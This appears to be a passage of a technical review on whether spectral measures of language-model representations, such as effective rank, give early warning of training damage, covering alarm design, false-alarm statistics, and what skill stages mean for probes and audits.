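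When developers adapt a finished language model, they often want warning of damage rather than of a new skill. The usual assumption is that damage makes representations collapse, so developers should monitor for collapse. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) take this approach for models trained repeatedly on model-generated text. They add the logarithms of the eigenvalues of a matrix of text embeddings and treat a sharp fall in the sum as a sign of collapse.

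Damage can have the opposite effect. In Wang's runs that repeated a few training examples endlessly, the total variance rose from 650 to 820 while the variance along the strongest direction fell from 85 to 75. If three eigenvalues changed similarly, from 4, 1 and 1 to 3, 2 and 2, the sum of their logarithms would rise from 1.4 to 2.5.

Wang therefore tested an alarm that responds to change in either direction. He trained Qwen3-0.6B normally for 300 steps, then trained four copies from that point. One continued normally, one used 15 times the usual learning rate, one trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, and one switched to maths problems at eight times the usual learning rate. He did this with three random seeds and checked five spectral measures every 10 steps on the same 256 held-out texts.

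The alarm added up deviations over successive checks, so a small but lasting change would eventually set it off. Wang set the limits for each seed using only the healthy runs from the other two seeds. He compared the alarm with a simple rule that was triggered when held-out loss rose more than three standard deviations above its healthy average.

| Training after the split | Spectral alarm (steps) | Loss alarm (steps) | Lead of spectral alarm in the three runs |
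|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | 10 to 20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight examples repeated | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Maths problems | 20 to 60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
| Normal | 60, 460, 450 (all false) | None | None |

The spectral alarm detected the damage in all nine runs, but it went off before the loss rule in only one, by a single check. It also went off in all three healthy runs, while the loss rule did not. A language model's loss needs no labels, because the text itself contains the correct next token. Wang concludes that spectral measures do not consistently give earlier warning but can help diagnose what went wrong, since rank rose first with repeated examples and fell first in the other two cases.

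But this test left little room for an early warning. In six of the nine damaged runs, the loss crossed its limit at the first check, so no other measure could have been earlier. The result also depends on how strict the loss rule is. After the switch to maths problems, the loss took 190 to 220 steps to rise by 0.3, a limit that Wang used when choosing the learning rate. Against that limit, the same spectral alarm would have been more than 100 steps early. A fair comparison would set both alarms to the same false-alarm rate, but Wang had too few healthy runs to do this. Whether the spectral alarm gives early warning of slower damage, which would be a better test, remains an open question.

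The false alarms arose partly because healthy runs differ from one another. One run's rank measure was 814.2, while the others were at 812.9 and 813.1. Within a run, the measure varied by only about 0.5 between checks, so the first run looked 2.4 standard deviations too high at every check. Wang's method ignores the first 0.5 of each deviation and adds up the rest, so the total grew by about 1.9 per check. At that rate it would pass 12, the lowest limit he used, after seven checks, or 70 steps, and the actual false alarm came at step 60. Measuring each run against its own starting point removed this alarm, but the other two healthy runs still had one.

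Even a correct alarm may not be a reason to stop training. The models that switched to maths got worse at the original text, but their loss on new maths problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends on what the developer wanted.

### Rank over several rounds of post-training

Damage could also build up over successive rounds without raising the loss much in any one round. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether falling effective rank predicts that the next task will be harder for a model to learn. They used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured each checkpoint on the same 12,000 texts. They also trained each checkpoint on an unseen task for a short, fixed period and recorded the result as a future-task score.

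The table shows one sequence of training. Effective rank is given as a share of the number of dimensions.

| After training on | Score on the current task | Effective rank | Future-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Maths | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |

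The paper says the current-task score rises at every stage, but it dips slightly after the code stage. A developer who watched only this score would still have missed the steady fall in the future-task score. Effective rank falls along with the future-task score, and the two have a correlation of 0.99 across the five rows.

But counting the rounds of training gives a correlation of −0.98, so these five rows can't show that rank adds anything beyond that count. The rows also have no error bars. Liu and colleagues propose a regression that accounts for the amount of training, and they acknowledge that such correlations do not establish a cause. A stronger test would compare models that had the same amount of training but ended with different effective ranks.

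These results don't contradict Wang's, because the two studies define damage differently. Wang measured the loss on held-out text, while Liu and colleagues measured the ability to learn something new. Together, they show that neither a fall nor a rise in effective rank is a general warning sign. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose in Tülu 3.1 during training on example answers, but it fell in Liu and colleagues' study after training on general instructions. The levels differ too. Wang's model began at 0.19 in its last layer by the same formula, so a limit from one study would be meaningless in the other.

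### A monitoring plan

A developer who wants to find out whether representations give useful warning could proceed as follows:

1. **Keep the inputs fixed.** About 10,000 varied texts would be in line with the 15,000 that Li and colleagues used and the 12,000 in Liu and colleagues' study. The number of vectors should be well above the number of dimensions, because 500 vectors can never show more than 499 directions.
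2. **Save early checkpoints close together.** Howe's warning came about 975 steps before induction. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a developer would usually still see it, but about 500 steps late on average, which uses up half of the lead.
3. **Measure several layers.** Effective rank can rise in the middle of a model while it falls at the end.
4. **Set upper and lower limits from healthy runs.** These runs should have different random seeds, and some should be kept aside to test for false alarms.
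5. **Use held-out loss as the baseline.** The loss rule should have the same false-alarm rate as the spectral one, and the developer should fix both before the run begins.

Running many tests will produce false alarms even when training is healthy. Tracking five measures in 12 layers at 100 checkpoints takes 6,000 tests. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a healthy run will produce 60 on average. These will tend to cluster, because neighbouring layers and checkpoints resemble each other, and a cluster can look like a real event.

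One solution is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole run below 5 per cent, we can divide 5 per cent by the 6,000 tests, so that each has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of a false alarm. If healthy values follow a bell curve, this moves the limits from 2.6 to 4.5 standard deviations. But a few healthy runs give almost no evidence about events that rare, and limits this wide may miss slow changes.

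A better approach is to treat the whole run as one test. For each healthy run, the developer records the largest deviation from the usual range in any measure, layer or checkpoint. A new run raises an alarm if its largest deviation exceeds all of these. With 19 healthy runs recorded, a new healthy run has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, regardless of how many measures are used or how closely they are related.

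A developer can train a small model nineteen times, but usually trains its largest model only once. Thresholds set on small models might not work on the largest one, since those that Howe fitted on one grokking task failed on another. Howe suggests that developers also train models in which a particular skill cannot form, to collect negative examples. These would help measure false alarms, but only for the skills that developers thought to block.

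### What stages mean for probes and audits

If a model can acquire a skill within a short stretch of training, not finding the skill before that stretch is little evidence that the model lacks it afterwards. At 1.07 billion tokens, repetition lowered the Pythia models' loss on random sequences by only 0.02, so an auditor checking for induction would have found almost none. At the next public checkpoint, repetition lowered the loss by 9.7, making the probability the models gave the correct token about 16,000 times higher than it would have been without repetition.

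Models can also lose skills during training. In Howe's study, the induction score of the smallest Pythia model had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. An audit therefore applies only to the checkpoint examined, and the released model needs its own audit, since post-training could also make it differ from earlier checkpoints.

A probe can stop working even when the feature it detects is still there. A linear probe measures activations along one direction. If the feature turns by 80 degrees and keeps its strength, the probe picks up only 17 per cent of the original signal and may fail to detect it. Ge and colleagues found that most features in Pythia turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions around step 1,000. After a transition like this, researchers should test the old probe on fresh labelled examples and fit a new one if its accuracy has dropped. If the new probe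 works and the old one doesn't, the feature's direction has changed. If neither works, the model may have lost the feature or represent it in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

Spectral measures can't replace such targeted tests, because an important direction may be too weak to affect them noticeably. If a model has an effective rank of 175, about the level of Wang's healthy runs, adding a direction that holds 0.01 per cent of the variance raises the effective rank by about 0.09. That change would go unnoticed, because Wang's healthy runs differed from one another by 1.6. The direction's eigenvalue might also lie within the range that noise produces. Yet weak directions can matter for a task, as they did for Pythia-1B on SciQ.

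The fixed set of inputs also limits what monitoring can detect. If a feature responds to only one text in 10,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains no such text, in which case no measure of the activations can reveal the feature. An auditor worried about a particular behaviour should therefore include texts likely to trigger it and test for it directly at every checkpoint that matters.
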